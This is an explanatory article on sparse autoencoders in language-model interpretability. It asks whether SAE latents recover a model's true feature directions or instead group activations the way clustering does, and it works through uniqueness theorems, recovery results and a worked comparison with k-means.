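# Sparse autoencoders: do their latents recover a language model's true directions, or group its activations as clustering does?

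## What does a sparse autoencoder do to a model's activations?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the activations (internal numbers) of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each long vector of activations as a sum of a few items from a big learned list. Researchers then try to label each item, for example as "French text" or "legal terms". The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers. By October 2026, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues had reviewed 138 studies of the method in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026).

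Researchers disagree about what an SAE's latents are. Many hoped they would be the directions the language model itself uses to represent concepts (the true-basis claim). Others now think an SAE groups a model's activations much as a clustering algorithm groups data points. On this view, the groups can be useful for a first look, but they are not guaranteed to be the ones a researcher wants.

### Activations, neurons and directions

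A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes every token through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called the activation, for each token. In Qwen3-8B, one of the open Alibaba models that *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers, the activation has 4,096 entries at each of 36 layers, so a page of 500 tokens yields 18,000 vectors. Researchers usually train SAEs on the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. They also train them on the outputs of the two parts of a layer: attention, which moves information between tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time.

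The individual entries of an activation are called neurons, and many of them make no sense on their own. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding and looked for a better one. Some neurons are easier to interpret, however, and later work has partly reopened the question of how readable they are.

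The linear representation hypothesis supplies a candidate. It holds that each feature (a property that the model itself represents, such as "this text is in French") has a direction in activation space, and that an activation x is roughly the sum of the directions of whatever features are present, each multiplied by its strength:

x ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here w₁ is the direction of the first feature and f₁ is its strength on the current token. A direction can have nonzero values in all 4,096 entries. A single neuron is then part of many directions and responds to many unrelated things. Early support for the idea that features are directions came from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

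A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model plausibly needs more features than that. The superposition hypothesis is that models fit in the extra features by using directions that overlap slightly. This causes interference, because a reading along one direction picks up a little of the others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, September 2022) showed small networks learning to do this when features are sparse, meaning absent most of the time. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why sparsity matters. Two features share a single number, with the first adding 1 and the second subtracting 1. Reading a positive number as the first feature and a negative number as the second fails only when both are present and cancel to zero. If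 each feature appears independently on one token in a hundred, that happens on one token in ten thousand.

If both hypotheses hold, every layer has a set of unknown directions, and the task is to find them from the activations alone. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) suppose that each activation is a sparse sum of unknown vectors, and aim to learn a dictionary that contains a close match for each vector. Mathematicians knew this problem as sparse dictionary learning long before language models existed, and it can be solved only under certain conditions.

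### From activation to code and back

An SAE has many more latents than an activation has entries, 16 times as many in most of the Qwen SAEs. It processes an activation x in four steps.

1. The encoder computes one number per latent. It multiplies the entries of x by that latent's learned weights eᵢ, adds up the products, and adds a learned constant: aᵢ = eᵢ · x + bᵢ.
2. A non-linearity switches most of these numbers off. In the original design it is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone: zᵢ = max(0, aᵢ).
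3. The result is the code z, a long list of numbers that are nearly all zero. Each entry, together with the conditions under which it is active, is a latent.
4. The decoder adds up one learned vector per active latent, plus a constant vector c: x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … The vector dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i, and x̂ is the reconstruction.

In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) use the word "latent" to distinguish what an SAE has learned from the features that the language model is supposed to contain, since the two may not coincide.

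Training adjusts the weights to make one quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term is the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the activation and those of its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the code's entries, weighted by λ. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that a high λ gives a sparser code but loses information, while a low λ gives an accurate reconstruction but leaves so many latents active that the code is hard to read. With no penalty, an SAE could reproduce its input without separating anything. Training uses no labels and leaves the language model's weights fixed.

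An SAE could halve its sparsity penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every number in its code and doubling the length of every decoder direction. To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues hold every decoder direction at length 1, and most later designs do the same.

The encoder is weak, partly by design. It multiplies an activation by a matrix and applies a ReLU, which is close to what an MLP does. Older dictionary learning algorithms instead search for the best sparse code for each activation separately. Bricken and colleagues tried several of these but chose the SAE, both because it can handle billions of examples and because they worried that a stronger method might find structure that the language model could not use itself, since it has no such search procedure. This worry is reasonable, but Shi and colleagues note that a later paper that takes up the argument leaves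 it to be tested empirically.

### An example with three directions

Suppose an activation has only two entries and an SAE has three latents, with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Each direction has length 1, and c is zero. If the language model produces the activation (1.2, 1.6), the first two latents can rebuild it as 1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1). The third latent can also rebuild it alone, as 2 × (0.6, 0.8), and so can mixtures of these two solutions.

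| Code | Squared error | Active latents | L1 penalty (before multiplying by λ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1.2, 1.6, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2.8 |
| (0.6, 0.8, 1) | 0 | 3 | 2.4 |
| (0, 0, 2) | 0 | 1 | 2.0 |

The error is zero in every row, so only the penalty differs. It is 2.8λ for using the first two latents and 2λ for using the third, so training pushes the weights towards producing the code (0, 0, 2). A penalty on the number of active latents would also be lower for this code, which uses one latent instead of two.

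This calculation does not depend on what the language model was representing. It gives the same result whether the model has a single feature along (0.6, 0.8), here at strength 2, or two features along the axes that happened to occur together in this proportion. In either case, if such activations are common enough, the training loss favors giving them their own latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues make the general point that the loss rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that recovering a specified structure is a separate matter.

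The L1 penalty also distorts the chosen code. If the third latent is active at strength s, the loss is (2 − s)² + λs, which is smallest at s = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the best strength is 1.9, although the true strength is 2. The penalty shrinks every active latent's strength to some degree.

The encoder can't produce (0, 0, 2) if its weights equal the decoder directions and its constants are zero. On (1.2, 1.6), it would compute 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The ReLU would keep all three because they are positive, and the reconstruction would be (2.4, 3.2), twice as long as the activation. The encoder has to learn different values. For example, weights of (1, −0.75) for the first latent give 0 on this activation and still give 1 on the activation (1, 0).

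### Other ways to keep the code sparse

Later designs mostly differ in how they decide which latents to switch off.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) introduced TopK SAEs for language models. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest numbers from the encoder and sets the rest to zero. The main loss no longer includes a penalty, so there is no shrinkage. In the example, k = 1 keeps the 2.0 and the reconstruction is exact. By choosing k, the user directly sets L0, the average number of active latents per activation, whereas the older method required trying different values of λ.

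TopK uses the same number of latents, k, for every token, regardless of how much there is to describe. BatchTopK pools the encoder's outputs over a whole batch of activations and keeps the largest, so the number of latents per token averages k but varies between tokens. After training, it keeps the outputs above a fixed threshold instead of pooling them.

In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent has its own learned threshold. Values below the threshold are set to zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. A threshold of 1.8 on every latent would solve the example. The loss penalizes the number of active latents rather than the sum of their values. Because that number changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient, so training uses an approximate one.

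Matryoshka SAEs choose active latents as BatchTopK does, but they are also trained to reconstruct the activation from a small first block of latents alone, then from a larger block that contains the first, and so on up to the full list. Latents in the first block have to stay general because that block must reconstruct the activation without the more specific latents later in the list. This training is meant to remedy feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on cases that a more specific latent covers.

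### What the user decides

Before training an SAE, researchers must choose how many latents it will have, how many may be active at once, which layer's activations to train it on, and what text to run through the language model, because the data alone don't determine these choices.

McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs at three places in every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models. These SAEs have between about 16,000 and a million latents, though only selected layers have the widest ones, and their L0 ranges from 10 to 150. For finding latents connected with some behaviour, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends about 262,000 latents and an L0 of 30 to 60, based on experience, but adds that the smaller sizes "may also prove useful". Gao and colleagues chose a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, late enough to contain many features but not yet specialised for predicting the next token.

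The training text also affects what an SAE's latents represent. In *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) mapped 16,384 latents from an earlier Gemma SAE. Many concerned programming, which they attributed to the amount of code in the training data. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues trained their SAEs further on chats containing real users' prompts and the models' replies.

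So the number of latents doesn't tell us the number of features. Shi and colleagues cite a warning from the first Gemma release that even 30 million latents would not prove there are 30 million features, since many latents probably overlap. Some latents may also be dead, meaning they no longer activate on any input. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents in large SAEs were dead when they did nothing to prevent it. With preventive measures, they reduced the figure to 7% in their largest SAE.

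Two measurements show how much of the activation survives. Explained variance compares the squared error of the reconstruction with the error from always guessing the average activation; a value of 1 means a perfect reconstruction. The second test replaces the real activation with the reconstruction inside the language model and measures how much worse the model predicts text. This loss can be large. With the 16-million-latent SAE of Gao and colleagues in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

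*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs on Qwen3-1.7B with an L0 of 80 and of 160. The higher L0 hardly changed explained variance but generally improved the model's predictions. A sparser code evidently loses some information that is a small part of the activation but important to the output, so high explained variance alone is weak evidence that an SAE has kept what the model uses.

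### How latents get their names

The latents of a trained SAE are unlabeled. To label one, researchers run a large body of text through the language model, collect the passages on which the latent is most active, ask another language model what those passages have in common, and use its answer as the label.

Cunningham and colleagues scored their labels with a procedure that OpenAI researchers had devised. A language model sees only a latent's label and predicts how active the latent will be on each token of other passages. The automated interpretability score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, where 1 is perfect and 0 means the label doesn't help. Scores varied widely among the first five latents in one of their SAEs, taken in arbitrary order. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, and a label about the number 5, with some weaker activity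 on names, scored 0.57. "Parts of individual names, especially last names" scored 0.33, and "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which means the predictions were slightly anticorrelated with the latent's actual activity.

A label can also score highly when it is too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that is active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label that covers every use of "stop" gets a high score for it, because the score depends mostly on whether the label covers the cases where the latent is active, and much less on how many other cases it includes. They add that the problem is worse in larger SAEs, whose latents are more specific. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a label as a hypothesis. They count support from hand-picked top examples as weak evidence, and give a label more credit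 when it predicts the latent's behaviour on unseen text, including near misses where the latent should be inactive.

Latents can also be labelled by their effect on the model's output. Shu and colleagues describe a method that compares a latent's decoder direction with the vectors the model uses to choose its next word. For one latent, the closest words include "food", "Foods", "consumer" and "product". Another method is to remove a latent's contribution and see how the output changes. When Cunningham and colleagues did this with a latent that is active only on apostrophes, the prediction that weakened most was the letter "s", as expected in a word like "let's". But this latent does not respond to all apostrophes, and two others cover contexts such as "I'll" and "don't", so the natural label, "apostrophes", is too broad for any of the three.

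### From one layer to whole model families

Two groups drew wide attention to SAEs in 2023. In September, Cunningham and colleagues published results on small open models of up to 410 million parameters. Their latents scored better on average than the directions found by older statistical methods, although the advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last. In October, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on 8 billion activations from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. They also asked whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They said they were agnostic, but suggested that finding similar latents in different models pointed to something real.

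The next year, researchers showed that the method worked on commercial models. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al.) reported SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. Roughly 12 million latents in the largest SAE were alive. Some latents responded to the same subject in several languages and in images, although the SAEs were trained only on text. In June, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported a 16-million-latent SAE trained on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens.

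Since then, public SAE releases have covered more models and more layers. Google DeepMind (2024) stored about 20 pebibytes of activations for the first Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 SAEs. Its successor covers every size of Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters. For this version, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of activations, roughly five times as much, and trained over a trillion SAE parameters in total. In May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team released *Qwen-Scope*, with SAEs for every layer of seven models, the largest of which has 35 billion parameters. Each SAE has between 32,000 and 128,000 latents, with 50 or 100 active on any given token.

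## What does it mean to say that latents are the model's true directions?

The true-basis claim is really five claims, and people often offer evidence for one of them as if it supported the rest.

1. Existence: each activation is, up to a small error, a sparse sum of directions from one definite set.
2. Uniqueness: no other set describes the activations equally well.
3. Findability: training an SAE leads to that set.
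4. Completeness: the SAE finds all of the set, including the rare and weak directions.
5. Use: the language model computes with those directions.

The linear representation hypothesis asserts only existence. Someone could accept it and still doubt that SAEs recover anything in particular.

The claim that true directions exist would be doubtful if many properties turned out to occupy curves or planes instead of single directions, or if a large part of each activation had no sparse description. Accurate reconstruction is weak support for the claim, since a long enough list of directions can reconstruct almost any data. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) is one attempt to state the claim in a form that experiments can check.

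Uniqueness fails if two different dictionaries are equally sparse and equally accurate. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call agreement between training runs a "bare minimum", because two SAEs that give different accounts of the same mechanism can't both be right. But agreement doesn't prove that either run is right, because the loss may have pushed both towards the same wrong answer.

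It is easiest to test whether an SAE can find the true directions by using synthetic data, because the experimenter chooses those directions and can check whether the SAE recovers them. How well the results apply to language models depends on how closely the synthetic data resemble real activations.

Completeness matters if the goal is to list everything a model represents. A gap shows up when a linear probe (a classifier trained on labeled activations to detect one concept) detects a concept that no latent tracks.

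Showing that a model uses a direction requires an intervention, such as removing the direction from the activations and observing how the output changes. Shi and colleagues treat identifying a direction and showing its causal role as separate levels of evidence. They point out that many properties are linearly readable even in randomly initialized networks, which have not learned to use them. However, an intervention can work as predicted even with a direction that is not one of the model's own. For example, adding the sum of two true directions to an activation should produce the effects of both features.

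### When is a sparse code unique?

The mathematics of recovery starts from an ideal case, in which every activation is exactly a sum of feature directions, x = f₁w₁ + … + fₙwₙ, and at most k of the n strengths differ from zero. Such a code is k-sparse. Suppose for now that the directions are already known. Could one activation have two different k-sparse codes, f and g? If it did, subtracting one sum from the other would give

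(f₁ − g₁)w₁ + (f₂ − g₂)w₂ + … + (fₙ − gₙ)wₙ = 0

Each code has at most k non-zero entries, so at most 2k of these differences are non-zero. Suppose that any 2k of the directions are linearly independent, meaning that none of the 2k is a weighted sum of the others. Then the left side can equal zero only if every difference is zero, which means the two codes are the same.

The condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If some 2k directions are linearly dependent, a weighted sum of them equals zero, and moving half the terms to the other side of the equation gives two k-sparse codes for one activation. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) proves both necessity and sufficiency using the "spark" of a dictionary. The spark, which Donoho and Elad introduced in 2003, is the size of the smallest linearly dependent group of directions, and k-sparse codes are unique exactly when the spark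 exceeds 2k.

In the earlier example, the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) have a spark of 3, because any two of them are linearly independent but all three together are not. Codes with one active entry are therefore unique, but codes with two are not. For example, the activation (1.2, 1.6) has both the code (1.2, 1.6, 0) and the code (0, 0, 2).

Directions drawn at random in a space of 4,096 dimensions almost certainly meet the condition for k = 50, which requires any 100 of them to be independent. A language model's directions aren't random. Suppose "king", "man", "woman" and "queen" each had their own direction, and "king" minus "man" plus "woman" equaled "queen" exactly. Then "king" plus "woman" would be the same activation as "queen" plus "man", so uniqueness would fail even for k = 2. One could answer that the true features must then be things like "royal" and "female" instead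 of whole words, but that is a view about which dictionary is right, and the condition takes the dictionary as given.

Noise makes the right code harder to identify, because two quite different codes reconstruct an activation almost equally well when a weighted sum of a few directions is merely close to zero. Theorems for noisy data therefore use a stronger condition, the restricted isometry property, which requires any combination of a few directions to have nearly the length it would have if those directions were at right angles. A large dictionary has too many such combinations to check them all, so Nelson and colleagues check the ones that occur in the data.

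### When is the dictionary itself unique?

An SAE has to learn the directions along with the codes. Even if each activation has a unique sparse code in a known dictionary, a different dictionary might reproduce every activation just as sparsely. Some alternatives are harmless, such as listing the directions in another order or doubling one and halving its strengths. But with no limit on size, a dictionary could also contain one direction for every activation in the training data. It would reconstruct each activation perfectly with one active latent, and we would learn nothing about the model from it.

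Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the true dictionary is still the only one of its size, apart from order and scaling, if the 2k condition holds and the data are varied enough. Such proofs use the fact that activations containing the same k features fill a k-dimensional subspace. With enough of these activations, any rival dictionary must also have k directions that span that subspace. If two such groups of features share exactly one feature, their subspaces meet in a line, which is that feature's direction. Enough overlapping groups determine every feature's direction this way.

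One version of the theorem requires k + 1 random examples of every possible combination of k features. For 32,768 features with 50 active, there are about 10¹⁶¹ combinations, while Gao and colleagues trained their GPT-4 SAE on 40 billion tokens. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) extended the result to noisy data and showed that far fewer combinations are enough, though its proof still uses an astronomical number of examples. Recovery may well succeed with much less data, but the theorems don't guarantee it.

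Garfinkle and Hillar also allow for a learned dictionary that is larger than the true one, but their guarantee weakens as the learned dictionary grows. In the best case, each extra direction removes one true direction from the guarantee, so no true directions are covered once the learned dictionary is twice the true size. SAE users don't know the true size, and they choose the number of latents for other reasons.

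Even a perfectly known dictionary may not determine the codes. Nelson and colleagues proved that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reach the same reconstruction accuracy while switching on different latents for the same activations. Two SAEs with matching decoder directions could therefore identify different concepts in the same sentence.

### Features that occur together

The proof idea also shows why uniqueness fails when two features, with directions w₁ and w₂, are always present together. Every subspace that contains one direction also contains the other, so no intersection isolates either of them.

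The simplest case is two features whose strengths keep a fixed ratio, like the pair along (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the earlier example. An SAE will learn only their normalized sum, (0.6, 0.8). More data or a better training method wouldn't help, since a model with a single feature in that direction would produce the same activations. Separating the two features would require other evidence, for example that a later layer used w₁ and w₂ for different purposes.

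If two features are always active together but their strengths vary separately, the activations spread over a plane, so one direction is not enough to describe them. But counting active latents can't distinguish the true pair of directions from many other pairs in the same plane.

One-way dependence, where one feature occurs only when another does, is more common, and it can also make the loss lower for the wrong directions. Suppose a model has a feature for program code, with direction (1, 0), and another for Python, with direction (0, 1), each at strength 1 when present. Python is always code, so a Python token has the activation (1, 1). Reconstructing it with the true directions takes two active latents and an L1 penalty of 2. If the SAE replaces the Python direction with (0.71, 0.71), it needs only one active latent and a penalty of about 1.41. Other code still has the activation (1,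 0), which the first latent reconstructs alone. The wrong dictionary therefore reconstructs all these activations as well as the true one does, with fewer active latents on Python tokens.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proved in general that, under the L1 loss, no optimal latent is active only when another particular latent is active. The analysis lets the codes take any non-negative values, so the result comes from the objective and not from the limits of an SAE's encoder. The absence of a hierarchy among an SAE's latents is therefore no evidence that the model lacks one, because the objective would break up any hierarchy the model had.

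Ordinary correlation between features is less of a problem. In the toy experiments of *Feature Hedging* (2025), SAEs with too few latents merged correlated features, but an SAE with as many latents as features learned the true ones. This result fits Dorrell's conditions, under which a pair of features is stable if each still takes its full range of values while the other is off.

### Two recovery results from 2025

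The classical theorems establish which dictionaries fit the data, but not whether training an SAE would find the right one. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) gave what they believe is the first proof that an SAE training algorithm reaches the right dictionary. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of a small, bounded number of features, that the features' strengths are non-negative and not too small, and that their directions are nearly at right angles. They also assume that, among the activations that contain any one feature, the share that also contains any other given feature is well below 1/√n, where n is the number of features.

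Under these assumptions, they first show that the features are identifiable in a loose sense. Any other dictionary that fits the data must either approximately match the true one or split each true feature into a group of directions that add up to it. Their definition of success therefore allows feature splitting, and someone with only the split dictionary would still have to work out which latents belong together.

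They then prove that a simplified training algorithm finds, for every feature, at least one latent with almost exactly the right direction. The full algorithm adjusts each latent's constant during training to control how often it fires, but the simplified one gives all latents the same fixed constant and trains only their weights. The proof needs more assumptions, including that the feature directions are random and that all features occur about equally often. It also treats the latents as if they learned independently of one another, which greatly increases the number required. With three equally strong features per activation and latents that fire 1% of the time, the formula requires roughly a million latents per feature, whereas three or fewer were enough in their simulations. The theorem doesn't cover the usual L1 or TopK training.

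The limit on co-occurrence seems to be real. In simulations with 256 features, the share of features recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√n, which is 1/16.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion with a different model. Their SAE has no constants and no sparsity penalty, and its encoder weights equal its decoder directions. Features occur independently, and any two that aren't perpendicular point partly away from each other. They show that, for certain regular arrangements of features, the true directions are an optimal solution, but the SAE can still get the features' strengths badly wrong. In one example, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two have opposite directions. The SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature appears weaker than the first and the third is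 missing.

No method, SAE or otherwise, could recover the strengths 1.0 and 0.8 here, because the directions are opposite and only the difference of 0.2 remains in the activation. A second example has three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0, which doesn't reconstruct the activation. A search for the sparsest code that reconstructs it exactly without negative strengths would still miss the true strengths. It would return 0.4, 0.2 and 0, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel.

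Cui and colleagues prove that features can be recovered fully and uniquely in the limit where they are so rare that an activation almost never contains two. Chen and colleagues' recovery result allows several features at once, but requires that their directions overlap little and that they rarely appear together.

### Do language models meet the assumptions?

The limit on co-occurrence is probably the hardest to believe. With a million features, the limit of 1/√n is one in a thousand. If features occurred independently, each would accompany every other feature as often as it occurs overall, so none could be present on more than about a thousandth of all tokens. A feature for French text or program code would break this limit on most training data. Features also don't occur independently, since legal terms appear with other legal terms and Python appears only in code.

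Features probably don't occur equally often either. Shi and colleagues cite measurements in which word frequency is roughly inversely proportional to rank, so the most common token appears about a thousand times as often as the thousandth. Features tied to particular words would vary in frequency just as much. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, the basic algorithm recovered far fewer of the rarer features once they occurred less than 0.3 times as often as the common ones. A variant that gives different groups of latents different firing rates performed better.

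Whether an SAE learns the true features also depends on its L0. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports a toy model with 50 correlated features, of which 11 are active on average. SAEs with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. When L0 was too low, every latent mixed several features. When it was too high, some latents did, though many were still correct. Nobody knows the true L0 for a language model, if it has one. Even with good settings, training may stop at a spurious minimum. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) shows that the loss has many such minima with polysemantic latents, and that an SAE can reach zero reconstruction error without recovering interpretable features.

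Nelson and colleagues tested this indirectly by changing the SAE to fit the recovery theory. They allowed negative strengths, discouraged near-dependence among directions that are active together, and gave the encoder several steps. On synthetic data built as exact sparse sums of random directions, the average similarity between matched decoder directions from different training runs rose from 0.61 for a TopK SAE to above 0.99. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model, the same changes lowered the average similarity from 0.81 to 0.80, although reconstruction improved. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck, but Pythia's activations also may not be sparse sums of the kind the theory describes. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

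An SAE returns a reconstruction and a list of latents even when the assumptions fail. People can label many of these latents, but as Shi and colleagues observe, a recognizable label is no evidence that the conditions of a recovery theorem hold. Dorrell found that real SAEs satisfy the optimality conditions on their training data and increasingly fail them on more distant text. But satisfying these conditions shows that an SAE has fitted its objective to the data, which it can do whether or not the data have true directions. Dorrell also worked out that when the number of latents has no practical limit, the optimal dictionary has a separate latent for each ray of the data, that is, for each set of activations that point the same way from a common origin, whatever features the model combined to produce them.

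## In what sense is a sparse autoencoder like a clustering algorithm?

The comparison with clustering comes from a discussion on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) explained why their team at Google DeepMind was giving SAEs lower priority. Linear probes had beaten their SAEs at detecting harmful requests, and the researchers were unsure whether "true concepts" exist for latents to capture. They also thought SAEs find far more structure than chance would produce, but that doesn't establish what kind of structure it is.

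One commenter under the post suggested that SAEs belong with unsupervised techniques such as "clustering algorithms", not with methods that discover a model's "true representational directions". Unsupervised techniques look for patterns in data without labels, and the commenter expected SAEs to share their usual strengths and weaknesses. They can quickly give a first understanding of a model or dataset, as many SAE success stories show. But their results are inconsistent. They often don't divide the data the way a researcher would like, and they leave "weird omissions or gerrymandered boundaries" that someone has to correct by hand. Once a researcher has a definite hypothesis, a method trained on labels will probably do better. The commenter thought SAEs could still help suggest hypotheses, but wasn't sure they did this better than methods that need fewer resources, some of which require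 only limited access to the model.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, agreed with most of this. He granted that SAEs do "fancy clustering while kinda-sorta linking those clusters to internal model mechanisms", and said he had already been treating them that way. He thought the people who needed to change their views a lot were those who had hoped for an exhaustive and highly accurate account of a model's computation. He didn't share that hope, because he thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, even vague interpretability should be useful already.

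Both were talking mainly about what to expect from SAEs in practice. SAEs also have an exact mathematical relationship to clustering, and it shows which parts of the comparison hold.

### K-means as an autoencoder

K-means is probably the best-known clustering algorithm. The user chooses a number of clusters, and the algorithm places that many centers among the data points, for example at random. It then alternates between assigning every point to its nearest center and moving every center to the average of the points assigned to it. Neither step can increase the total squared distance between the points and their centers, so the algorithm converges, though not always to the smallest possible total.

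Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, write k-means as an autoencoder. Its code z has one entry per cluster. The entry for the nearest center is 1 and all the others are 0. The decoder direction of latent i is the center mᵢ, and the constant c is zero, so the reconstruction of an activation x is simply the nearest center:

x̂ = mᵢ

The squared error is ‖x − mᵢ‖², and adding it up over all activations gives exactly the quantity that k-means tries to minimize.

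The encoder also looks familiar. The squared distance to a center expands to

‖x − mᵢ‖² = ‖x‖² − 2mᵢ · x + ‖mᵢ‖²

In the squared distance ‖x − mᵢ‖², the term ‖x‖² is the same for every center mᵢ, so the nearest center is the one with the largest value of mᵢ · x − ½‖mᵢ‖². This has the same form as the first step of an SAE, eᵢ · x + bᵢ, with the center mᵢ as the weights eᵢ and −½‖mᵢ‖² as the constant bᵢ. K-means keeps only the largest of these values, as a TopK SAE with k = 1 does, but then replaces it with 1.

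### One latent of any strength

Now let the active entry take any positive value, and give every decoder direction length 1. The reconstruction becomes zᵢdᵢ, which can be any point on the ray from the origin along dᵢ. The error is smallest when zᵢ = dᵢ · x, which leaves an error of ‖x‖² − (dᵢ · x)². The latent with the smallest error is therefore the one whose direction makes the smallest angle with the activation, so activations are grouped by direction regardless of their distance from the origin.

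A sparse autoencoder can group activations differently from k-means. Suppose there are four activations, (1, 0), (5, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (4, 3). The first two lie along one direction at strengths 1 and 5, and the last two lie along another direction at the same strengths. K-means with two clusters puts the two weak activations together and the two strong ones together, for a total squared error of 5.2. Grouping them by direction would give an error of 16. An autoencoder that uses one latent per activation, with variable strength, does group them by direction. It learns the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) and reconstructs all four activations exactly.

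*Minimalistic Unsupervised Learning with the Sparse Manifold Transform* (2022) treats a closely related method, dictionary learning with one active entry, as k-means, or as spherical k-means if every vector is first rescaled to length 1. Without that rescaling, long activations influence the learned directions more than short ones do.

Grouping by direction works poorly when the groups are compact clumps. A small SAE trained directly on points in a plane can't pick out round clumps, because each latent can only detect a direction. It does much better if each point is first converted to a long list of numbers based on its distances to about 100 reference points. With as many latents as there are clumps, and one latent active per point, the SAE then usually finds well-separated clumps almost perfectly, though it is less reliable on a grid of many clumps.

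### Several latents at once

The last step is to allow k active latents. Suppose an SAE has four latents, which respond to French, German, law and cooking, and exactly two are active on every activation. There are six possible pairs, so the SAE divides the space of activations into six regions:

| Region | French | German | Law | Cooking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | active | active | | |
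| 2 | active | | active | |
| 3 | active | | | active |
| 4 | | active | active | |
| 5 | | active | | active |
| 6 | | | active | active |

Each latent is active in three of the six regions. Region 2 would contain French legal text, and its reconstruction is c + z₁d₁ + z₃d₃. Region 3 would contain French recipes, and its reconstruction is c + z₁d₁ + z₄d₄. The French latent contributes the same direction, d₁, in both.

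This SAE has six separate clusters if a cluster is a region, or four overlapping ones if a cluster is the set of activations on which one latent is active. Every activation belongs to two of those four. The second meaning matters in practice because researchers label latents, not regions. A Qwen SAE with 32,768 latents, 50 of them active at a time, has about 10¹⁶¹ regions, which is far too many to label.

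An SAE can use far fewer latents than k-means uses clusters, because its groups can overlap. K-means needs 200 clusters to give every combination of ten languages and twenty subjects its own group. An SAE can represent the same combinations with 30 latents, one for each language and each subject, with two active at a time. It can also describe a combination that never occurred in training, such as a recipe in a language whose training texts were all about law, provided the language model represents the language and the subject as separate directions that are added together.

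Makhzani and Frey's *k-Sparse Autoencoders* compared TopK with k-means as early as 2013, when using the learned codes to classify data. Earlier work had found that k-means codes work better for classification if a point can belong partly to several clusters, even though training assigns it to only one. Similarly, the k-sparse autoencoder gave slightly better results when it kept somewhat more than k entries after training.

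### What kind of regions does an SAE draw?

Budd and colleagues generalize this picture. Within each region, a ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK SAE multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector, which makes the SAE a piecewise affine function. K-means is the simpler case in which the output is constant within each region.

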